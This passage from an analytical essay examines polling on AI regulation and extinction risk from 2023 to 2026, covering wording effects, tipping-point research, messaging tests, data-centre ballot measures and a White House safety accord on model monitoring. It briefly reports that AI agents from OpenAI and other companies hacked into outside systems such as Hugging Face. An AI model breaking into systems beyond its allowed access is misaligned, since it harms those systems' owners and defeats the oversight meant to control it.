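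Public First's poll for Politico seems to contradict this. The Blaze reports that 48% of Americans wanted a pause, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% didn't know. But that poll didn't offer a slowdown as an answer, and many people who chose a slowdown in Quinnipiac's poll would probably have chosen a pause without that option.

The most detailed figures come from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. The institute is an American think tank that has published polls in favour of caution since 2023. It recruited people from opt-in panels and weighted the results by traits including education and vote. Most questions made people choose between two policies, which makes it harder to agree with everything.

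| Measure | Pollster | For | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow AI down | Quinnipiac University Poll | 86% | 9% |
| Mandatory standards rather than no regulation | AI Policy Institute | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | AI Policy Institute | 71% | 13% |
| Required government review rather than voluntary review | AI Policy Institute | 65% | 22% |
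| A temporary ban on more powerful AI rather than no regulation | AI Policy Institute | 63% | 17% |
| Slowing down AI development | Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | 55% | 13% |
| A pause rather than continued development | Public First, in The Blaze | 48% | 31% |
| Stopping until safety can be evaluated, as one of four options | Quinnipiac University Poll | 30% | 66% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI rather than mandatory standards | AI Policy Institute | 21% | 66% |

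The two rows on a temporary ban show how much support for a ban depends on the alternative. The ban would have stopped companies from building anything more powerful than today's systems until research proved such systems safe, which makes it an indefinite pause. It got 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards. Similarly, 57% chose a ban on local data centres over data centres with no AI rules, but 38% chose it over data centres whose AI had to meet safety rules. Many people who choose a ban in a poll apparently want some form of oversight, and choose the ban when no other option provides it.

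By contrast, the 78% figure probably overstates support for mandatory standards, because the alternative in that question placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users, which few people would defend. The 65% who preferred required to voluntary review is a better guide to how many people want rules with legal force, because companies and politicians actually propose voluntary review.

The order of the table also depends on how strong each measure would be in practice, which the wording can hide. *AI Safety Toplines* (October 2025), from the American campaign group Demand Progress, found that 76% of adults would require companies to prove their systems safe before release, while 12% would not. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a highly capable AI system is safe, so a strict version of the law would keep new models off the market for years. Some of the 76% might be happy with that,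 but others would be surprised, because the requirement sounds like a normal product rule.

Demand Progress had just asked whether AI could soon be used in dangerous ways, such as developing biological weapons or blackmailing users, which may have made people more cautious. But only 63% said yes, so at least 13% of adults wanted proof of safety without having said that they expected such dangers.

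### Americans wanted a slowdown in 2023 too

Americans already preferred caution when few of them thought of AI as a cause of extinction. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports a July 2023 YouGov survey of 1,001 people, commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, in which 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. By September 2026, unprompted awareness had nearly tripled. In a Quinnipiac poll that month, 77% said companies should slow down or stop and 5% wanted them to speed up.

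The two questions differ, and the Reuters/Ipsos figure of 55% shows how much such differences can affect the results, so opinion may have changed by more or less than five points. But these polls show no growth in support comparable to the growth in awareness. Support for mild measures may have had little room to grow because most people already supported them.

Other early American polls on PauseAI's page showed equally large majorities. In one by the Sentience Institute, a think tank whose research includes public attitudes to AI, 71% supported regulation that slows AI development, 69% a six-month pause on some kinds of development, and 63% a ban on AI smarter than humans. Support for a pause was much higher than the 48% in Public First's poll, but a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development is a smaller commitment than an open-ended one.

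### Britain, Australia and the six-country poll

In a poll for Politico, Public First asked 12,407 people in six countries whether AI development should pause. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on the poll, people chose between pausing further development to reduce the risks, because AI is already good enough, and continuing it, because it would bring "significant benefits".

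The Russian news site 72news.ru gives most of the national figures. It describes them as the shares of people who see a risk, but their range matches the one Irtafax reports for support for a pause.

| Country | Would pause development |
|---|---|
| Britain | 50.8% |
| Canada | 50.2% |
| France | 48.3% |
| United States | 47.7% |
| Germany | 45.1% |

Spain lies somewhere between Germany and Britain, and it had the largest share in favour of continuing, at 39.8%. The lowest share was 30.6%. *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026), from topontiki.gr, correctly calls these results a plurality for a pause, whereas Digi24 calls them a majority. Support for a pause passed 50% only in Britain and Canada, by less than the 2.2-point margin of error.

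Germans and Spaniards were also less likely than the others to see a risk that AI would destroy humanity, so support for a pause was weaker where people saw less danger. This is weak evidence of a link, since it covers only six countries. In the United States, 63% of people saw at least a moderate risk and 48% chose a pause, so at least 15% saw such a risk but didn't choose a pause.

The question combines two ideas. Someone who thinks AI is already good enough might choose a pause out of satisfaction or indifference, without fearing the risks. A respondent who wants AI to cure diseases but also fears it has no obvious answer.

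British support is higher when pollsters don't mention benefits. PauseAI lists a YouGov poll in which 87% of Britons would back a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release, and 60% would outlaw the development of AI smarter than humans. In another, 74% thought the government should prevent superhuman AI from being created quickly. More Britons supported a permanent ban in YouGov's poll than supported a pause in Public First's, even though a ban is stricter. The phrase "smarter than human" probably raises support because it describes what alarms people. American voters show a similar pattern in an undated AI Policy Institute poll that PauseAI also lists. In that poll, 49% supported an international treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI, and 70% supported preventing AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities.

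PauseAI's selection may be one-sided, but organisations that don't campaign for a pause have also found large majorities for rules. In YouGov's *Where do Europeans stand on artificial intelligence*, between 55% and 73% of people surveyed across seven EU countries in 2025 said effective regulation mattered more than encouraging development. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* summarises a survey of nine European countries as showing demand for rules, not bans.

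In Australia, the Ready Research survey of early 2024 found that about nine in ten people wanted a national body to regulate AI. When asked for the government's top priorities, at least a quarter chose requiring safety audits before release. The rest ranked other things higher but did not necessarily oppose audits.

### Costs, benefits and China

People may change their minds about a law when they hear of a drawback they hadn't considered. The drawback pollsters mention most often for AI regulation is slower progress, and it barely reduces support. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% still supported required standards "even if" they slowed development. This is weaker evidence of firm support than it seems, because most Americans wouldn't regard slower development as a drawback. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say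 AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% told AP-NORC, an American polling centre, that AI was developing too fast, and only 8% that it was too slow.

Competition with China is a harder test of support for regulation, since it is the main reason President Trump gives for not slowing down. Pollsters have asked Americans about it in several ways.

- In December 2025, about 80% of voters told Fox News that they preferred careful development and 20% preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China, according to Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*.
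- In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% to stay ahead of the rest of the world.
- In the Quinnipiac poll later that month, 81% put safety before staying ahead, though 69% also said that it was important to compete with China.

At least half of Quinnipiac's respondents must therefore have put safety first and also thought that competing with China mattered. Pollsters make it easy to give both answers by asking which is more important in general. Hardly anyone will choose against "safely and responsibly" when all they would give up is first place in an abstract race.

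Public First asked whether people would accept their country falling behind others in exchange for a more responsible approach to AI. In several of the six countries surveyed, more people said yes than no. But almost half of Trump voters thought the United States shouldn't fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. They were also nearly evenly split on a pause, with 44% for it and 40% against, compared with 58% and 28% among Harris voters. Concern about falling behind China seems to weigh against a pause, at least for conservatives, even though most Republicans support safety standards. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 77% of Republicans chose mandatory standards over no regulation, only five points fewer than Democrats.

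*UK Compass*, a British report based on a survey of 2,774 adults, suggests that support for regulation falls when people would notice a loss in their own lives. It found that 85% wanted stronger laws on AI. Respondents also chose between safety and economic opportunity on six subjects. They preferred regulation on four of them, by margins of between three to one and seven to one, but were almost evenly divided on digital ID and access to health service data. Those two could make it simpler to see a doctor or deal with the government, whereas most people lose nothing they can see when an AI company has to submit a model for testing.

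None of the American polls mentions a comparable drawback of a pause, such as a delay to a new medicine or a fall in the stock market. Pauses and bans are therefore the policies most likely to lose support in a real political fight, when opponents would bring up such drawbacks repeatedly.

### A majority for preventing extinction?

In December 2025, when 24% of his sample named AI, Barten concluded that "a majority is still unlikely" for regulation aimed specifically at extinction rather than, say, job losses. Later polls seem to refute him. In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute survey, 78% chose mandatory standards, which were described as guardrails against extreme risks, including AI that evades human control. In the same survey, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI was serious and that Congress should make sure someone addressed it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*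 (Labow, 2026) reports AP-NORC's finding that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

The AP-NORC result is the most convincing of these because people weren't asked to agree with a statement, and they didn't call everything important. Only about half said promoting innovation was extremely or very important, and slightly fewer said so about competing with China. The AI Policy Institute's 84% comes from a question that invited agreement with a statement combining a claim about the risk with a demand for action.

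However, people can want humans to keep control of AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. For example, a nurse may not want software to decide on a patient's treatment. Even people who do think of extinction may have supported the same law for other reasons.

Barten's statement can mean two things. If he meant that a majority wouldn't support laws that would reduce the risk of extinction, he was probably wrong when he wrote it. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 US adults conducted around the start of October 2025. According to PauseAI, the institute found that 64% wanted companies either never to build superhuman AI or to wait for proof that people can control it safely. The Demand Progress result is from the same month.

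Barten may still be right if he meant that most people wouldn't support such laws *because of* the risk of extinction. Only a third of the Observatory's sample named AI in August 2026, and support for a pause, the measure most closely tied to that danger, was still short of a majority a month later. A pollster could test this by splitting a sample randomly in half and describing the same law to one half as a way to prevent human extinction and to the other as a way to prevent fraud or job losses. If Barten is right in this sense, the extinction version should get clearly less support.

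### Jobs and other everyday reasons

Most people who want AI regulated have more immediate reasons than extinction. In the AP-NORC poll, protecting workers was as high a priority as keeping AI under human control. One respondent, a Minnesota truck driver named Ron Theusch, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up *The Terminator*. If a pollster asked him about a law on AI, his answer wouldn't show which of the two worries was behind it.

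CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do*, from March 2026, found that people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were more likely to want to restrict it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% of respondents in a nationally representative survey of 1,330 citizens, conducted in February and March 2026, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

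| | Worried about their own job or hours, among those employed | Say the government has done too little |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 50% | 77% |
| Independents | 41% | 72% |
| Republicans | 32% | 53% |

Worry and support go together here, but party could explain both, since Democrats generally favour more regulation and had a Republican government to blame.

Fear for one's own job, like unprompted awareness, is too rare to account for most of the support. About six in ten American adults have a job, and 41% of workers in the Annenberg survey were worried about losing theirs or having their hours cut, which is roughly 25% of adults. Even if all of them wanted more regulation, they would be only about 40% of the people who wanted it. Many of the rest may be worried about other people's jobs, or about their children. In the Australian survey, far more people wanted the government to focus on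 catastrophic outcomes than on job losses.

Age might help to separate the motives, because retired people have no job to lose, but pollsters have reported conflicting results on age and AI since 2023. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Only half of the younger group preferred mandatory review to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters. Those results would be strong evidence against fear of job loss as the main motive, but AP-NORC found that people under 30 were more concerned about the pace of AI than people over 60. It would be unwise to base an explanation on either result.

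### Distrust

Another possibility is that people who distrust technology companies are both quicker to believe that AI is dangerous and keener to regulate it. The two attitudes would then go together even if neither caused the other. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that in July 2023, 82% didn't trust the companies to regulate themselves. Sarah Myers West, who runs a research centre critical of the industry, told Vox that people had learned from a decade of crises caused by technology. They had learned this from social media before most of them had heard of ChatGPT, which would explain why support for regulation was already so high in 2023.

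But people can distrust AI companies without believing that AI could cause extinction. A quarter of the French respondents in the September 2026 poll thought that warnings from AI company staff were a marketing ploy. People who think this may want strict laws because they believe the companies lie, including about extinction.

People can also want more regulation without being pessimistic about AI. In the Annenberg survey, 83% of people who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative said the government had done too little, as did 57% of those who expected equal amounts of good and harm and 43% of those who expected a very positive impact. The most pessimistic group was only 22% of the sample, and it works out to 28% of those who wanted more regulation. The group that expected equal good and harm made up the same share. They may see AI as most people see cars or medicines, as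 a useful product that somebody should inspect.

### How much awareness could add

The experiments suggest that telling people about extinction has some effect on their support for regulation, and so that distrust and everyday worries don't fully explain that support. The participants in the April 2023 study can't have become much more distrustful, or more worried about their jobs, in the few minutes between the two sets of questions. In Johanna Roniger's experiment, which unlike that study had a control group, all three articles about catastrophic risks increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI.

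The 2023 figures give a rough estimate of how much awareness affects support. On average, about 41% of participants named AI for the first time or moved it up their list, and firm support for a government pause rose by 13 points, or about one new supporter for every three people whose awareness rose. The ratio is about one in five without the CNN and CNBC items, which contained arguments for a pause. Unprompted awareness rose by 22 points between April 2023 and August 2026. If the same ratios applied to the country, that rise would have added between 4 and 7 points to firm support for a mandatory pause.

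The true effect could easily be smaller. The Observatory measured support within minutes and had no control group. Someone who slowly picks up the idea that AI could end humanity may also react differently from someone who has just read an article about it. The effect could also be larger if people who hear the same warning for years become more convinced that somebody must act. Either way, an effect of this size is too small to see in the polls on safety standards and slowdowns, where wording alone moves the result by 20 points and most people are in favour anyway. It would matter more for a pause, which Americans favour by 48% to 31%, because another 22-point rise in awareness could produce a majority.

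## Whether wider awareness changes politics

When the Existential Risk Observatory published its 34% figure in August 2026, it said that higher awareness seems to make regulation significantly more likely. The survey can't show this, because it measured what people think of, not what governments do. Otto Barten had already argued for this link when the American figure was still 15%, writing that low awareness is a major reason why bills such as California's SB 1047 fail, since people who don't see a problem see no need to solve it.

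SB 1047 is an awkward example. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Both houses of California's legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Most of the legislators evidently saw a problem, even though few Americans at the time named AI as a possible cause of extinction. Barten could reply that Newsom would have hesitated to veto a bill that voters felt strongly about. But knowing of the risk would not have been enough to make voters care about the bill.

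For awareness to produce a law through public pressure, people have to learn of the risk and care enough to act or vote on it, and politicians have to notice and pass something. News coverage can probably inform people of the risk, but the argument seems weakest in assuming that they will then care enough to act or vote on it.

### Few people vote on it

Gallup's monthly question about the most important problem facing the country is open-ended, like the Observatory's. AI has no category of its own in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. The closest is the advancement of computers and technology, and no more than 1% of Americans gave an answer in that category in any month from April to October 2026, including October, after warnings from AI company staff had filled the news in September.

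People are much less likely to pick AI in answer to Gallup's question than the Observatory's, because they are choosing among all the country's problems, not just the ways humanity could die out. Gallup may also have counted some people who fear losing their jobs to AI under unemployment. But it wouldn't have counted anyone who said AI might kill everyone that way, so not many people can have given that answer.

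Other polls on priorities found similar results. In The Argument's poll, only about 2% of voters both called extinction from AI likely and put AI among their two most important issues. CBS News (2026) reported that when voters in the November 2026 midterm elections chose their most important issue from a list, they picked the economy most often, followed by the state of democracy.

A small group can still affect an election if its members will switch their votes over one issue, especially in a close race. Nobody has shown that the 2% would do this, and candidates would struggle to appeal to them without knowing who they are.

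Wider awareness could also have effects that don't depend on voters. In its targets for 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory expected that informing the public debate would bring more talent, money and research institutes to the field, and lead people who already knew of the risk to give it higher priority. The Dutch parliament passed its motion on the subject when at most about a fifth of the Observatory's Dutch participants named AI. If awareness works this way, the important figure is how many officials, researchers and donors take the risk seriously, which can't be measured with a sample of 300 ordinary Americans.

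*From Catastrophic to Concrete* gives a reason not to rely on this route. When the public isn't paying attention to an issue, lobbies and institutions mostly decide what happens, and the technology industry has a strong lobby. The industry has set up political committees to help elect legislators who oppose AI regulation, copying a strategy that worked for the cryptocurrency industry.

### The tipping point

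Barten has suggested that awareness may not need to reach a majority. He wrote that, according to research on other subjects, a tipping point occurs somewhere between 10% and 25% awareness, and he wondered whether the same would happen with AI risk. Both ends of that range match well-known studies of committed minorities.

The 10% comes from a mathematical model in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011). Everyone in the model starts with opinion B, except for a small share who hold opinion A and never change their minds. At each step, a randomly chosen person voices an opinion to a randomly chosen neighbour. If the listener doesn't hold that opinion, they add it to the one they have. If they already hold it, both people drop any other opinion. Roughly speaking, someone who holds B has to hear A twice in a row to convert.

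When the committed group is small, most people who start to waver soon hear B again and go back to it. Once the group exceeds about 10% of the population, B collapses. The time *T* that a population of *N* people needs to convert completely, if everyone can talk to everyone, grows as

T ∼ exp(αN) below the threshold

T ∼ ln N above it

where α is a positive number that shrinks to zero as the committed share approaches 10%. Below the threshold, doubling the population roughly squares the time, so a whole country would in practice never convert. Above it, doubling the population adds only a small fixed amount of time.

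The 25% figure comes from an experiment by Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), reported in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, people in random pairs saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who insisted on a different one.

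In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five where they made up between 25% and 31%, at least 72% of the others were. In one case, success depended on a single extra confederate.

Centola and colleagues noted that their result conflicts with the models that predict 10%, and they said they don't expect 25% to apply everywhere. According to *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), published estimates range from 3.5% to 40%. With a range that wide, nearly every wave of the Observatory's series could count as close to a tipping point.

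The bigger problem is that these studies are about people who push a position and never give it up. The confederates typed the new name in every round, whatever the others did. Someone who writes "nuclear war, pandemic, AI" in a survey may never have mentioned AI risk to anyone, and may write something else next month. The roughly 2% of voters who think extinction is likely and rank AI among their top issues would be a closer equivalent to the committed minority, but even they may not be trying to persuade anyone.

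People in the naming game also had a financial reason to agree with each other, but people don't lose money by disagreeing about what might end the world. Embarrassment may work a little like the game's penalty, since some people seem to feel silly writing "AI" and might speak up once enough others do. That would be a tipping point in what people are willing to say, but it wouldn't produce a law by itself.

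AI also has committed enthusiasts, but neither the 2011 model nor the experiment included an equally stubborn opposing group. A follow-up model, *Evolution of opinions on social networks* (2011), added one. For some sizes of the two groups, the population in that model can settle into either of two stable states. Campaigning can also strengthen the other side. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), a multidisciplinary review, warns that badly designed efforts to start a tipping process can cause a backlash on polarised subjects such as climate change. It also notes that critics think researchers use the term "tipping point" too liberally.

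The awareness data don't show a tipping point either. The American figure had passed 10% by April 2023 but hardly rose over the next year. It passed 25% only after the December 2025 wave, too recently to tell whether that was a tipping point.

### The case for talking about jobs and children

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues, contrary to Barten, that warnings about extinction don't move people to act, and that campaigners should talk about harms closer to people's daily lives. The paper comes from the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI, and two partner organisations.

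A survey on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages for each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages. For each question, people picked the message most likely to get them to act, for example by signing a petition or writing to a politician, and the one least likely to. A message scored well if people picked it as most likely more often than as least likely.

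Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children came second and had the most consistent scores. Existential risk came last. The paper's abstract describes it as the weakest theme across all demographics, but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method forces people to choose, so they can't agree with everything. But it measures only how the messages compare with each other. Existential risk could have come last whether all 18 messages would have moved people to sign a petition or none would have. Nobody in the test signed anything or contacted anyone. The paper's focus groups also cast doubt on the winning theme, because participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own job as a political issue. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

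Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages about extinction. The average for the mental health theme was negative, but it would have been zero without one unsuccessful message about an AI therapist. A single weak message could have lowered the average for existential risk in the same way. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, although AI-designed weapons are one of the ways AI could cause extinction. People may respond to a catastrophe when they can picture how it would happen.

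The paper gives three psychological reasons for the poor result. People avoid and defend themselves against reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth and so find rapid AI progress hard to believe, and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The paper acknowledges that these reasons are inferred from research on other subjects.

The first reason fits badly with other evidence. If people shut out frightening messages about death, Johanna Roniger's fearful article should have had little effect, but it raised perceived risk the most. The paper also mentions *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion, and attributes its success to the fact that many people still remembered the Second World War. Those memories could explain why the danger didn't seem remote, but fear of dying should still have led people to shut out a film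 about mass death. The third reason is more convincing, and it could also explain why the weapons messages did better.

The test also took place in October 2025, when there was no well-known case of AI escaping control. Nine months later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The paper argues that people judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind. If so, a message about extinction that began with the Hugging Face break-in should do better than the ones tested. Reactions in Engagious' focus groups in August 2026 suggest the same, but repeating the original test with such a message would provide stronger evidence.

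The paper's goal is still to reduce extinction risk, but indirectly. Public anger about suicides linked to chatbots, for example, could lead to required safety tests, independent audits and liability rules, which would also help prevent catastrophes. The paper compares this with environmental policy, where worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into one agenda. It acknowledges that lawmakers might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing about loss of control over AI.

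### When voters did care

The midterm elections of November 2026 showed how politicians react when voters care about an issue related to AI, in this case data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. The question named data centres, which inflates these figures in the same way that prompting inflates measures of concern. About nine in ten voters told CBS News that government corruption was a major factor.

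The ballot measure results are harder to dismiss. Voters approved 40 of 41 measures restricting data centres and related construction, including a ban in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Politicians had noticed the opposition before election day. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced a halt to new permits. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, who told voters the halt existed in name only.

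The last two steps of the argument can therefore work quickly, even when the president is on the other side. But fear of extinction played at most a small part. In a survey of 1,000 Americans in August 2026, 65% opposed data centres in their communities. When asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Another 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry, and only some of them can have been thinking of extinction.

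General attitudes to AI seem to have mattered more than these answers suggest. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters thought AI would do more harm than good and that these voters opposed having a data centre nearby, while those who expected AI to help society were more open to one. Some people who distrust AI may have complained about water and noise because those concerns are easier to explain.

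This looks like good evidence for the approach in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, since people acted on something they could see from their street. It is weaker evidence that such action reduces the risk of extinction. The restrictions don't require anyone to test a model. A shortage of data centres would slow AI companies down by limiting their computing power, but a company that can't build in Ohio can build in another state.

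They may still lead to rules that do. The August survey's researchers argue that Democrats, who won control of Congress, now have an electoral reason to take up AI regulation. Among opponents of data centres, 48% intended to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican, and opposition remained linked to voting intention after the researchers accounted for party and ideology. That doesn't prove the issue won votes. Trump backed data centres, so people who had turned against him may have turned against data centres as well.

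### The White House accord

The most direct political response to fears about AI itself was an agreement that Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. They committed developers of the most capable models to four layers of control:

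- monitoring of what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks the monitoring
- an independent outside auditor
- a board committee that oversees all of this

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves, though the text allows for the measures to become law later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing. The large majority of Americans who wanted mandatory safety standards got part of the substance of those standards, but companies are not legally required to follow them.

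Public awareness probably deserves little credit for the accord. Under the accord, companies are to make sure their models don't hack into other systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Anthropic had also disclosed four cases and Meta one. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* also places the agreement after these reports. The accord came three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned and 17 days after Dario Amodei, who signed it, published his essay in favour of slowing down. Awareness had already reached 34% by August, when there was no such agreement.

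There are some signs that public opinion mattered. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that one stated aim of the accord was to give the public greater confidence that advanced AI is safe. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence at the White House. Executives would probably say this whatever the polls showed, but by late September most Americans were telling pollsters they were worried, and a voluntary accord is an easy way to reassure them.

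A similar agreement in 2023 suggests that high awareness wasn't necessary for the one in 2026. In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, promised the Biden White House that they would have their models tested before release. This came less than two months after the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction, when only about one in eight Americans in the Observatory's samples named AI. Awareness was much higher in 2026, but the agreement again consisted of promises.

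The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Trump was much more hostile to regulation than Biden, so it may have taken more pressure to get him to sign anything. Awareness may also have strengthened the other causes. Coxon's resignation might have got far less attention in a country where hardly anyone had heard that AI could end humanity. But the accord could work against the Observatory's hopes. If it reassures enough people, Congress will feel less pressure to pass a law.
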